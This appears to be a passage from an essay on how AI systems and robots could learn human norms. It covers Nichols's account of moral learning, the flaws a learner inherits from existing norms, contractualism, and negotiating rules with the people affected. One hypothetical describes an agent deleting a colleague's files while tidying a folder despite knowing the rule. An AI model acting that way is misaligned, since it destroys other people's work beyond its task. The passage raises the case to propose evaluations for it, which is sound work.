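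May suggests that Nichols's account of moral learning could help engineers build moral competence into AI, and that AI could in turn help test the account. If machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would be some evidence against the account. A language model's success would be weaker evidence for it, because such models are trained on far more language than any child hears. A model may state correctly that people condemn reading a colleague's files because its training text contains thousands of sentences saying so, and still be unable to infer a new rule from four examples.

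A model that can state a rule may also fail to apply it while doing something else. An agent might answer correctly when asked whether it may delete a colleague's files, but fail to notice that it is about to delete them while tidying a folder. Questions about norms therefore test only part of what a user needs. A better test is to give the agent a task that it could finish faster by breaking an unstated rule, and record what it does. As with the bus lane, the test should vary how much time breaking the rule would save.

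### Learning norms or agreeing on them

A machine that inferred human norms perfectly would still inherit their flaws. May similarly points out that children, in Nichols's account, learn mainly from what parents or society count as violations, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. One narrow rule May mentions gives men but not women the right to vote. A child in a society with that rule could reason flawlessly from the examples around her, using the size principle to work out exactly whom the rule excluded, and conclude that it was correct.

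Norms also change for reasons that a statistical learner might not anticipate. May discusses Americans' growing acceptance of gay people. Polls found this change across age groups and religious denominations, so younger generations replacing older ones can explain little of it. May thinks a larger factor was that people discovered that relatives and friends they loved were gay, and could not reconcile that love with their disapproval of other gay people. Nothing in the training of a machine that learned from recordings of past behaviour would have led it to detect this inconsistency. It would have learned the old norm and kept following it until enough new recordings outweighed the old ones.

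An alternative is to treat norms as agreements. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes that people aim at arrangements that would benefit everyone involved, but use rules and other shortcuts because working one out from scratch each time would take too much effort. On this view, people can set a rule aside when it plainly fails to serve its purpose, and can handle new cases.

Suppose a colleague has a broken leg and the back lift is out of order. No record contains a colleague on crutches using the front lift, so a robot that had learned "only visitors use the front lift" would expect her to climb the stairs. Almost anyone in the office, visitors included, would agree that she should use the front lift. To reach the same conclusion, the robot would need to know the rule's purpose, which isn't in the record of lift journeys. Asking what people would agree to works less well in the atrium,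 where a robot that followed only the rules people would agree to on their merits would probably start walking anticlockwise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 for negotiating the norms that AI systems follow. One reason to do this is that machines create situations for which human behaviour offers no precedent. Watching people use a lift for ten years won't reveal whether a parcel robot should give up its place to someone in a hurry, or how many robots may ride at once. The people who share the lift with the robots have a better claim to decide these questions than the engineer who writes the software.

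Negotiation has drawbacks too, since it takes time and the people who take part may not speak for those who don't. People also can't state every rule they follow. Partington and colleagues note that people make fine distinctions about when moral rules apply, though hardly anyone teaches these distinctions explicitly. A committee that tried to write them all down would leave many out, and a robot that assumed anything unlisted was allowed would break many rules the committee took for granted.

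The robot could watch the office for a month, then write a readable list of the rules it suspects and its confidence in each. Its colleagues could delete any that are coincidences, keep the clockwise rule if they like it, and add an exception for people on crutches. They would find it much easier to correct a draft than to write one, and the robot would no longer have to guess whether they avoid the front lift because of a rule or because it is slow.
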